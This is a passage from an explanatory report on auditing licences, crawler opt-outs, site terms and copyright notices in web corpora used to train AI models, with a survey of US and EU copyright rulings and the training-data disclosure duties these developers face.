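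This check could only remove domains, so any domain that the first checker had wrongly rejected stayed out. A domain stayed in if the model and the first checker both wrongly approved it. The page has the placeholder "todo" in place of the number of removed domains, so the model's contribution is unknown. According to the page, the maintainers have since removed documents with incorrect licences, and they ask users to report others.

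Giving a model the words around each marker would be more precise. The notices "Photo: J. Silva, CC BY 4.0" and "All articles on this site are under CC BY 4.0" contain the same licence, but a current model should easily recognise that the first covers one photo and the second covers every article on the site. It should also recognise that a notice about icons doesn't cover the text. C5 doesn't yet store the surrounding words, though its README lists them as a planned addition.

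The amount of computation would be moderate. Covering all of C5 at 200 tokens per document would mean processing about 30 billion tokens, a fifth of the corpus's full length. The number could be much smaller, because pages on the same site usually share a footer, which the model would need to process only once.

Some cases would remain uncertain for any reader. An unexplained CC BY badge in a footer may apply to the articles, the site's design or everything on the page. Researchers would need a random sample of pages with licence markers from a general crawl, labelled by people who had looked at the whole page and the site's terms, to measure how often a model gets the scope right. None of these projects has published such a test.

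### The licence on the collection

The publisher of a web corpus often puts a licence on the corpus itself, and an auditor can easily mistake it for a licence on the pages. Hugging Face, for instance, says FineWeb is released under "the permissive ODC-By 1.0 license". ODC-By covers only the compilation, which people may reuse if they credit its source.

Such a licence covers the compiler's own rights in the collection. Baack and colleagues explain that in some jurisdictions, collecting and arranging existing material gives the compiler rights in the arrangement. The European Union has a special right of this kind for databases. The compiler can license those rights to others, but can't change the terms of the underlying works. Baack and colleagues report that many people nevertheless believe Dolma, another corpus under ODC-By, is openly licensed throughout.

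Some publishers state more clearly what their licence covers. HPLT (2023), a European project that builds multilingual web corpora, says that it owns none of the text and licenses only the "actual packaging", under CC0. It also tells copyright owners how to request removal of their work. An automatic tool that read only the licence label would still record CC0, the most permissive Creative Commons option, for a corpus whose pages may nearly all be under full copyright.

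The collection licence can also be stricter than the terms of its contents. Van Oort and colleagues redistribute the GPT-NL corpus under CC BY, although it includes public domain books. Anyone may copy those books without giving credit, because licensing the collection doesn't restore their expired copyright.

The Allen Institute for AI licenses its Creative Commons dataset as a collection under ODC-By and separately records, in a metadata field for each document, the licence that the program found on the page. FineWeb's builders did not select pages by licence, so its ODC-By label does not indicate the licence of any page. If the Lisbon article were in FineWeb, an auditor should record ODC-By for the collection and no licence for the article's text, citing the "All rights reserved" in the footer of the archived page as evidence for the second entry.

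## Reading opt-outs, site terms and copyright notices

Like the Lisbon article, most crawled pages have no open licence on their text. The publisher may still have stated other terms, for example in a file for crawlers, in the page's code or in the site's terms of service. An *opt-out* is a signal by which a rights holder refuses crawling, text and data mining or AI training. An auditor can record an opt-out anywhere, though its legal force varies by country.

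### Who sets each signal

| Signal | Who controls it | What it covers | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Server operator | Paths on one host | Which crawlers may fetch them |
| Page-level tag or header | Publisher or server operator | One page or file | Mostly how search engines may show it |
| Terms of service | Site operator | The site or service | Any condition, in ordinary prose |
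| Copyright notice | Whoever published the page | Often unclear | Who claims to own the work |
| AI preference (draft standard) | Usually the server operator | One file or a set of paths | Whether AI developers may train on it |

The file robots.txt sits at the top of a website and lists crawlers by name. A short one might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin/
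```

Here the operator asks GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, not to fetch anything. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, and those may fetch anything outside the admin folder. To refuse AI training this way, an operator has to know the name of each company's crawler. Authors often have no say, since a journalist usually can't edit the robots.txt file of the magazine that publishes the article.

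*Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports Google's position that the robots.txt standard covers crawling, not later use of the content. But Google uses the file for one rule about later use. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) says a site can name "Google-Extended" there to keep its pages out of Gemini training and *grounding*, which means basing an AI's answers on retrieved pages. The site stays in Google Search, including its AI Overviews. A robots.txt block can therefore be evidence about one crawler's access, as with GPTBot, or about certain uses by one company, as with Google-Extended.

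Publishers can also put instructions in a page's HTML (the robots meta tag) or in the HTTP header that the server sends with a file (X-Robots-Tag). *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026) lists both among Google's search controls, along with data-nosnippet, which keeps part of a page out of search excerpts. Most of these instructions concern search, but Microsoft has treated two of them, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals of AI use. It will stop doing so on 1 March 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). An auditor who finds NoArchive on a page therefore needs to know when the page was crawled to interpret it.

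An auditor can use a copyright notice to find out whom to ask for permission, or as a reason to doubt an open licence label that names a different rights holder. The notice alone doesn't mean that the rights holder has refused training.

### AI preferences

An operator who wants search engines to fetch a page, but doesn't want anyone to train on it, can't express this in standard robots.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a remedy since early 2025. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a "Content-Usage" line, which an operator could put in robots.txt or in the header sent with each file:

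```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /open/ train-ai=y
```

The rule with the longest matching path applies, so this operator allows training on pages in `/open/` and refuses it elsewhere. No preference applies to pages in `/drafts/`, because crawlers aren't supposed to fetch them. An auditor who finds such a page in a corpus shouldn't read the missing preference as permission.

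A companion draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), defines "train-ai" as any use of an item to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. The result for each item is "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and the draft sets no default for "unknown". If statements conflict, a refusal outweighs a permission.

The quotation marks in `train-ai="n"` make the operator's preference invalid, so a program that follows the draft will record "unknown". The auditor should also store the original line, because a human reader would have no doubt about what the operator meant.

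The definition of "train-ai" has also changed. The December 2025 version (Keller and Thomson, 2025) limited it to *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The August 2026 version has no such limit, so the same opt-out now covers training a small image generator, which the earlier wording may not have covered. An auditor needs to record which version was current at the time of the crawl.

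#### Where the standards stand

The IETF group has struggled to agree. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes it as "back to square one" in November 2025, after an earlier draft failed its last round of review. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious terms and was aiming for a minimum viable product, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The August vocabulary still carried a warning that it did not reflect consensus. By late October the group was trying to distinguish AI-generated answers as a third use, besides training and search, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026). In November, Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) reported progress towards settling the definition of training and a mostly provisional agreement on search. The group was still arguing about the broader category of AI use.

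On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler mechanism, proposed by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts the name of a purpose where robots.txt normally has a crawler's name, so existing programs can read it without new syntax. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks adoption by these companies might make it the usual signal anyway. All four have promised support by 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* adds that the company's existing crawler controls will continue to apply. Google will also apply the signal to grounding, Rijo reports, so its effect will depend on which company reads it.

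Other formats can state more than a yes or no. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers attach machine-readable licence terms, such as a demand for payment. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a participant's remark that RSL and another format, Content Signals, both have an AI input category meant to be compatible with the IETF's work. Content Signals are different from CC signals, a Creative Commons proposal. IETF's *AI.TXT*, a draft with a similar purpose, would add another file, for preferences, licence terms and required credit.

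Opt-outs take many forms, so it is hard to show that a page has none. Van Oort and colleagues point out that EU law requires an opt-out to be machine-readable but doesn't require it to be in robots.txt, and that no available crawling tool finds every kind with an acceptable error rate. They therefore doubt that Common Crawl's compliance with robots.txt is enough. An audit that finds no opt-out should list the signals it checked and report "none found" for those, rather than state that the publisher did not object.

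### Copyright notices in CommonPool

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for several kinds of signal in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image–caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl. CommonPool contains the captions and the web addresses of the images, so its users download the images themselves. The researchers studied two subsets, the smaller of which contained 4.8 million images with English captions that were still online.

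They searched for patterns such as "©" and "copr" in the captions and in text extracted from the images by optical character recognition. They also checked whether the copyright field in each image's EXIF metadata was empty.

| Where the notice was | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text inside the image | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| Copyright field in the metadata | 108,951 | 2.27% |
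| Any of these | 123,096 | 2.56% |

Judging by the counts, fewer than 750 images had a notice in more than one place. Searching only the captions would have found less than a tenth of the total. The rates were nearly the same in a subset ten times as large, so the researchers estimated that about 122 million English-captioned images in the full dataset have such a notice.

Some of these images carry permissions rather than refusals, because the search patterns included the names of the six Creative Commons licences. A filled-in copyright field could also contain an open licence or a camera's default text. An auditor would have to read the wording to separate these cases from refusals.

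Watermarks were more common, but programs were bad at finding them. The researchers labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106 (11%). They then tested four detectors on these images. The most precise had 51% precision and 59% recall, although its precision was 99% on a standard test set. The detectors tended to flag other text in a picture as a watermark. LAION-5B, a similar dataset, comes with a watermark score for each image, but at the usual threshold those scores had only 34% precision and 51% recall. An auditor can use such scores to choose images for inspection but shouldn't discard or clear images based on them alone.

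### AI crawlers and robots.txt

The Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 study of consent traced changes in robots.txt files and site terms for three text datasets. It found growing restrictions on AI training, according to Lee and colleagues, and cases where a site's terms and robots.txt file had different restrictions.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on images. They took the 50 domains that supplied the most images in the smaller subset, 2.1 million in all, and fetched the current robots.txt files from the hosts in those domains. The last column below divides their counts by 2.1 million.

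| Name in robots.txt | Images on hosts that use the name | Images on hosts that block it entirely | Share of hosts' images where named | Share of all 2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 538,431 | 93.1% | 26% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 313,920 | 88.8% | 15% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 301,344 | 262,029 | 87.0% | 12% |
| Google-Extended | 219,512 | 180,111 | 82.1% | 9% |
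| `*` (any crawler not named) | 475,139 | 18,595 | 3.9% | 1% |

The 26% is a better guide to how many images a GPTBot rule would affect than the 93.1% for GPTBot, one of the percentages the paper emphasises. Operators seldom name an AI crawler except to block it, so a high rate is expected. No host that named Google's image crawler as "googlebot-image" blocked it entirely, which suggests that many operators object to AI companies but still want visitors from search.

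The last row matters to people who download CommonPool because their software doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot by default, so only the rules for unnamed crawlers apply. A developer could fully comply with robots.txt and still train on images from hosts that have blocked every well-known AI crawler.

The study also lists "claudebot" and "ClaudeBot" separately, although the robots.txt standard ignores capitalisation in crawler names. An auditor's program should merge such entries before counting.

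### Site terms

Terms of service are harder to process because they have no standard wording, so two of the researchers classified the terms of the 50 domains by hand. Domains whose terms prohibit scraping but don't mention AI supplied 57.1% of the 2.1 million images, and domains that prohibit both scraping and AI use supplied another 3.2%. Domains whose terms limit content to personal, research or non-commercial use supplied 33.4%.

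These percentages are shares of images, not of domains, so a few large hosts can determine the result. The researchers didn't read the terms of the smaller domains, so the 60% figure is equivalent to only about 26% of the 4.8 million images.

For many images in CommonPool, the audit checked the wrong site's terms. A magazine may store its photographs on Amazon's servers, and Amazon's terms don't show what the magazine allows. Services that deliver files for other companies supplied 27.1% of the images, and website hosts supplied 18.6%. To find the right terms, an auditor needs the address of the page that displayed the image, which CommonPool doesn't record. Text corpora that record page addresses avoid this problem.

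A program could do much of the reading. It would follow the link to the terms, usually in the footer, save a dated copy, and use a language model to pick out the clauses on copying, scraping and AI. Searching for the word "scraping" would not be enough, because some terms forbid scraping only under certain conditions, such as when robots.txt doesn't permit it. Xu and colleagues' licence reader missed about a fifth of the use restrictions in software licences, and site terms are less standardised. The program should therefore store the exact clause behind each label, and a person should check a sample that includes sites where the program found no restriction.

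### Opt-outs that appear after the crawl

Suppose Common Crawl fetched a page in 2021, the site blocked CCBot in 2023, and a developer built a corpus from the old crawl in 2025. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, the robots.txt file in force when the crawler fetched the page determines the preference. A later change takes effect only after the crawler has fetched both the new file and the page again. This can be delayed slightly because crawlers may reuse a stored copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours.

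To apply this rule, the auditor needs the signals as they were around the crawl date. The archived HTML contains the page's own tags, but robots.txt and the terms are separate documents, so the auditor has to find copies of them from that time. If none exists, the auditor should record "unknown" rather than use the current version.

The crawl-date rule is predictable, and a developer can't be expected to honour an objection that nobody has made yet. But the lack of an opt-out in 2021 is poor evidence that a site consented to AI training. Site operators could not have blocked GPTBot by name, for example, before OpenAI announced it in 2023. A stricter rule also removes pages crawled before the site objected. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, did this by applying later robots.txt opt-outs to older crawls.

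The CommonPool counts suggest that a retroactive rule might remove about 15% of images from the 50 largest domains if it honoured only blocks on CCBot, and about 26% if it honoured blocks on GPTBot. It might remove about 1% if it honoured only blocks on all unnamed crawlers. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a corpus "respects robots.txt" unless its builders also give the crawler names and the date.

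Lee and colleagues suggest that the blocks on CCBot appeared after Common Crawl had archived the pages, since Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. This is plausible, but the blocks may also be older than the crawl. Common Crawl took the image addresses from web pages, while the researchers checked the robots.txt files of the hosts that store the images. If a blog displays a picture stored on another site, Common Crawl can fetch the blog page without breaking the other site's rules. Only dated copies of the robots.txt files could show whether the blocks came before the crawl.

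A retroactive rule can also remove too much. If a domain has changed hands, the new owner's robots.txt file doesn't show what the previous owner wanted. A block on a whole site covers any openly licensed articles on it.

### A page with conflicting signals

Suppose an online magazine publishes an article that ends with the notice "This article is licensed under CC BY 4.0". The site's terms forbid automated collection. Common Crawl copies the article in March 2022, and in October 2023 the magazine blocks GPTBot and CCBot. An automatic system working in 2026 could record the following:

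| Signal | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | Declared CC BY 4.0 for the article | Archived page, March 2022 |
| robots.txt at the crawl | CCBot allowed | Archived copy from the same week |
| robots.txt now | GPTBot and CCBot blocked | Copy fetched for the audit |
| Site terms at the crawl | Automated collection forbidden | Exact clause from a dated copy |
| AI training preference | Unknown | No valid statement found |

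The entries don't necessarily contradict one another. The licence concerns what people may do with the article, whereas the block and the terms concern how they obtain it from this site. The IETF group also agreed in April 2026 to treat access and later use separately. The author may have chosen the licence while the magazine wrote the terms, and the system can't determine from the page which of them owns the copyright. It also can't determine whether the magazine blocked the crawlers to prevent training or to reduce the load on its server.

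No agreed order of precedence settles the case either. Keller and Thomson's rule that a refusal outweighs a permission applies only to statements in their vocabulary, and a block on GPTBot isn't one. They add in their draft that an agreement explicitly permitting a use would probably override a stated preference, but they don't specify whether a public licence such as CC BY counts as an agreement. At the April meeting, one participant proposed that site terms should prevail over preferences. Others objected that a site writes its terms alone rather than negotiating them, and that such terms mostly govern human visitors. The August draft leaves the question to the applicable law.

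The system should therefore keep the CC BY declaration, flag the objections to access, and leave the conflict for a person to resolve. If the author has posted the same article under CC BY on a personal site that allows crawlers, the corpus builders could take that copy instead, since the magazine's restrictions on access would not apply to it.

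## What the law requires and what a detected licence settles

Copying that magazine article for training, publishing it in a dataset and showing passages of it to a chatbot's users are separate acts, and each may need the owner's permission even if the others don't. The CC BY notice permits all three if the developer gives credit. But if the law already allows an act, the developer doesn't need the licence and needn't meet its conditions. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences states this.

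| Act | United States | European Union | When the detected licence matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Fair use, case by case | Text and data mining exception, unless the owner has opted out | If fair use or the exception fails |
| Publishing the dataset | Fair use, but harder to show | Mining exception doesn't extend to it | Nearly always |
| Output that reproduces a work | Fair use, judged on the output | Mining exception doesn't extend to it | Whenever the output copies protected expression |

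Licence findings are most useful when a dataset is published, because open licences were written for people who pass copies on. Anyone may republish an unmodified GPL file if they include its notices and the licence text, and the GPL doesn't extend to unrelated works in the same collection. A dataset publisher could therefore include a GPL file on those terms, although most corpora leave such files out. An unlicensed file comes with no such permission. Kandpal and colleagues point out that unlicensed material limits developers' ability to share their training data, and that the Pile, a well-known text corpus, has already faced takedown demands.

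### Fair use in the United States

Fair use is a defence to a claim of copyright infringement. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No factor is decisive alone. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is *transformative*, meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

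Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that it was fair use to train language models on books and to scan printed books that Anthropic had bought. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that he considered the company's central library of pirated copies separately. He ruled against Anthropic on that point, and the company later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

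In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria also found the use highly transformative. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he held that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. But he suggested that other authors might win by showing that a model floods the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more competitors. Neither ruling binds other judges, so this disagreement may decide later cases.

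The authors in these cases had not offered their books under open licences, so the judges had no licence terms to interpret. In *Bartz*, the result depended on where the copies came from. A licence label may not show this, as with the pirated books in Books3.

The same issues arise in the pending litigation against OpenAI in New York. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that how a developer obtained the material bears on market harm and isn't a separate use. They also disagree about lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance says that a market for training licences exists and that harm to it counts, while Sag replies that owners can't control the market for transformative uses and that licensing at internet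 scale is impossible.

Detected licences might bear on this second dispute, because openly licensed works differ in how easily their owners could show a lost fee. An author who offers text to everyone under CC BY would have trouble showing one, while a company that releases code under the GPL and sells exceptions to businesses could do so more easily.

#### The limits of the ROSS decision

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI developer that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, framing the questions with thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The court upheld a ruling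 that the use of 2,243 headnotes infringed copyright and was not fair use, because ROSS used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete with it directly.

ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright, but this did not make the training lawful. A licence scan of the memos would probably not have revealed the problem, because the contractors had copied the wording of the headnotes into new documents.

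The decision's reach is uncertain because ROSS's system did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. ROSS has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

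Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of *merger*, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters for code as well, because there may be few sensible ways to write a short function. Copying such a function might not require a licence, even if the file's header includes a licence notice.

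### Open-source licences and Doe v. GitHub

In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers (unrelated to the Jane Doe in the earlier example) sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI coding tool trained on public repositories. The programmers had published code on GitHub under various open-source licences. They allege that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without their names, copyright notices and licence terms.

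The programmers suing GitHub relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing copyright management information. The Ninth Circuit rejected this claim on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) reasons that removing information means taking it away from a copy of an existing work, whereas Copilot creates a new work that never contained it. The court declined to consider the programmers' "input" theory of liability because they had forfeited it, so a corpus builder who strips licence headers from files before training can't treat the ruling as approval.

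Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the decision as a refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. His organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had filed a brief urging this result. The complaint contains no claim of ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright or whether training on the code was fair use.

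Two claims for breach of contract remain. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the trial court had earlier let the claim over open-source licence violations proceed. These claims could matter a great deal to developers, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and doesn't automatically excuse a breach of contract. Developers can argue that they never accepted the licences, which they didn't need if the copying was fair use, and that federal copyright law overrides such contract claims.

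Anthropic tried a version of the second argument when Reddit sued it for allegedly scraping posts to train Claude. In March 2026 a federal judge held that Reddit's contract and tort claims were not really copyright claims and sent the case back to a state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not…* The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had broken Reddit's terms, but the ruling gives developers a reason to record site terms even for pages where they expect to win on fair use.

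### The European mining exception

EU law has a written exception for text and data mining instead of a general fairness test. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for mining if they have lawful access to the works. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. The exception covers software as well as text, and people may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

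An owner can exclude a work by expressly reserving the right to mine it. The reservation has to be machine-readable if the work is freely available online. A separate exception, in Article 3, covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions, and owners can't opt out of it.

A licence label can therefore be misleading. Suppose a company finds a CC BY-NC article with no opt-out. The licence doesn't permit commercial use, but Article 4 may permit the company to copy the article for training anyway. Creative Commons says its licences don't count as opt-outs, so the NC label alone would not change this. If the owner has validly opted out, the company needs permission, and then the NC condition matters.

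#### Rulings in Hamburg and Munich

Much of the case law comes from German courts. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, for downloading his picture to check it against its caption. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. In December 2025 the appeals court agreed and found that the general mining exception applied too. A notice in ordinary English on the picture agency's website prohibited automated downloads, but the photographer had not shown that software could interpret such a notice in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The case concerned preparing a dataset, and LAION had not trained a model on the picture.

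In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which represents songwriters. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model and held that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. It also found that reproducing the lyrics in the chatbot's answers to users infringed copyright.

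The two results are compatible, at least in principle. A developer may be allowed to make temporary copies for analysis but not to keep a retrievable copy of a song in the finished model. An auditor can't predict from the licence record whether a model will keep such a copy, because memorisation depends on the training as well as on the text.

#### The case before the EU's highest court

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union is *Like Company v Google*, brought by a Hungarian publisher over Google's Gemini chatbot. The court's adviser gave his view on 3 November 2026 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), which finds that using works to train a language model involves reproducing them. He also considers the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with normal exploitation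 or unreasonably harm the owners. In his view, the test gives no reason to read the mining exception more narrowly.

This part of the opinion may never become law. Szpunar advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The opinion is not binding, and the judges have yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026).

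Szpunar is stricter about answers that Gemini builds from news pages it retrieves when a user asks a question. He concludes that producing such answers can violate press publishers' rights in some circumstances. A developer might therefore be free to train on a news article but still need permission to reuse it in an answer.

### Whether a model derives from its training data

Copyleft and share-alike terms would affect a model's own licence only if the developer needed permission to train on the work, the model counts as an adaptation of the work, and the developer distributes the model. If fair use or the mining exception covers a company's training, the company has no licence terms to comply with at this stage. CC BY-SA and the ordinary GPL also don't restrict a company that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, because their copyleft and share-alike conditions apply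 only to people who share an adaptation. The Affero GPL might, because it also has a rule on use over a network.

The argument that a model is an adaptation starts from how training works. Van Oort and colleagues note that one can describe the data's effect on the model's weights as a transformation or translation, and they cite evidence that models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. They regard the legal question as unresolved and chose the cautious assumption for GPT-NL.

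The opposing argument is that a work's influence on a model isn't enough to make the model a derivative work. Under US law, a derivative work has to incorporate some of the original's protected expression, and most works leave no recoverable passage in the weights. In 2023, at an early stage of *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria dismissed as "nonsensical" the theory that Meta's language models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. England's High Court took a similar view in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, holding that an image generator that doesn't store copies of its training pictures is not an "infringing copy".

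The Munich ruling doesn't necessarily contradict these decisions. A model may contain a famous lyric that occurred thousands of times in its training data and nothing recognisable from a blog post that occurred once. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a model contains a particular work than whether it contains copies in general. Since models tend to memorise frequently repeated text, an auditor can start with the works that have the most copies in the corpus.

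Treating the whole model as an adaptation of every work would also create conflicts between licences. GPL-2.0-only and GPL-3.0-only each require the entire derived work to be under that version, so nobody could distribute a model derived from one file under each without breaking one of the licences. Developers therefore could not always comply by choosing the right licence for the model. These conflicts don't prove the theory wrong, because incompatible licences already prevent programmers from combining some programs.

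### Whether developers can give credit

Permissive licences also have conditions. If a model is an adaptation of its training data, as GPT-NL's policy assumes, anyone who distributes a model trained on a CC BY article must credit the author, just as they would have to apply share-alike terms for a CC BY-SA article. Accepting CC BY therefore leaves the derivative-work question open, but crediting authors is easier than meeting a condition on the model's licence.

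Kandpal and colleagues consider attribution fairly straightforward when someone redistributes a dataset, since the author and licence can stay with each document. A developer who distributes a model could publish the same records and link to them. That might be enough for CC BY, which allows credit in any reasonable manner, including a link to a page with the required information. The MIT licence is less flexible because it requires the notice itself in every copy. A developer could put millions of notices in a file beside the weights, but only if the corpus builders had kept them.

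Crediting the right person for a particular answer is much harder. Linking a model's predictions to the training examples that influenced them is an active area of research, according to Kandpal and colleagues. The problem is easier when the output copies a passage exactly, because a program can search the training data for the passage and retrieve the notice. But if the same function occurs in 50 repositories, the search may find 50 different names, and only tracing the copies back can show who wrote it first.

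In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence, such as attribution, may be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. But these conditions apply only where the user needed the licence to use the work.

### Why identical scans lead to different verdicts

Corpus builders have to decide which data to accept before the courts have answered these questions. BigCode left copyleft code out of version 2 of The Stack partly because it was unsure how the copyleft community felt about training, but it kept unlicensed code. Van Oort and colleagues wanted data that companies could use even if the law turned out to be strict.

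They assumed that a model may be an adaptation of its training data, so they excluded no-derivatives (ND) licences. They also excluded share-alike licences, because on that assumption a company that distributed the model would have to use the same terms. They excluded non-commercial (NC) material because they wanted to permit commercial use. For code, they accepted only Apache-2.0, MIT, BSD and the Unlicense, which they considered common and relatively easy to apply to model training.

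The share-alike rule kept the text of Wikipedia out of GPT-NL's training data. As a partial replacement, van Oort and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata, a database under CC0, into Dutch sentences and had a language model rewrite them. They concede that the result is less natural than human writing. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text generated by language models because it is unclear whether anyone may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

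The Common Pile includes CC BY-SA works because its definition of "open" allows share-alike terms, but not non-commercial (NC) or no-derivatives (ND) terms. KL3M, another corpus for language models, excludes CC BY-SA works and as a result consists almost entirely of government documents, according to Kandpal and colleagues. It holds about 3 terabytes, compared with 7.6 for the Common Pile.

The Common Pile's licence rules are stricter for code than for text. Its definition of "open" does not exclude the GPL, but its builders accepted only software licences on the Blue Oak Council's permissive list.

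The table applies the three policies to the same scan results. The Stack's column covers only source code.

| Scan result | The Stack v2 | Common Pile | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code under MIT | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Code under ISC, a short permissive licence | Keep | Keep | Exclude |
| Code under GPL-3.0-only | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Code with no licence found | Keep | Exclude | Exclude |
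| Text under CC BY | – | Keep | Keep |
| Text under CC BY-SA | – | Keep | Exclude |
| Text under CC BY-NC | – | Exclude | Exclude |

None of these differences comes from scanner error. A company relying on the European mining exception could add another column and keep all seven items, as long as it had lawful access and found no valid opt-out. It would then need a reliable search for opt-outs more than a reliable licence scanner. If it also wanted to publish the dataset, it would still have to check the licences.

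### What developers have to disclose

These policies are visible because the builders published their data and methods. Most commercial developers don't, so outsiders depend on what the law makes developers reveal. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Both duties apply to open-source models too.

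The Act requires a policy for the whole model, whereas explicit consent from copyright holders settles the copyright question only for the material it covers. Van Oort and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they state that such consent immediately satisfies the copyright provision.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

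The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It asks developers to:

- give the amount of training data in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text;
- name the large public datasets they used;
- state whether they used data licensed from rights holders, data from other private sources, data from users or synthetic data;
- name their crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content (smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer);
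- describe the measures they took to respect opt-outs.

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the number and types of data points, and the period of collection. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the datasets and whether these include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

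A developer's answer on whether its training data contains copyrighted material is of little use to a licence auditor. A developer that used only MIT-licensed code would answer yes, and so would one that used pirated novels, because both the code and the novels are copyrighted. AB 2013 doesn't require a list of the licences, so the developer's summary need not distinguish the two cases.

#### Whether an outsider could scan the data

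An outsider can't run a licence scan on either kind of summary, because neither includes the files. The European summary does give a few starting points. If a developer names The Stack v2, an auditor can retrieve the files from Software Heritage and scan them. But unless the developer volunteers the information, the auditor won't know whether the developer used the whole dataset or only the permissively licensed part, which might look quite different.

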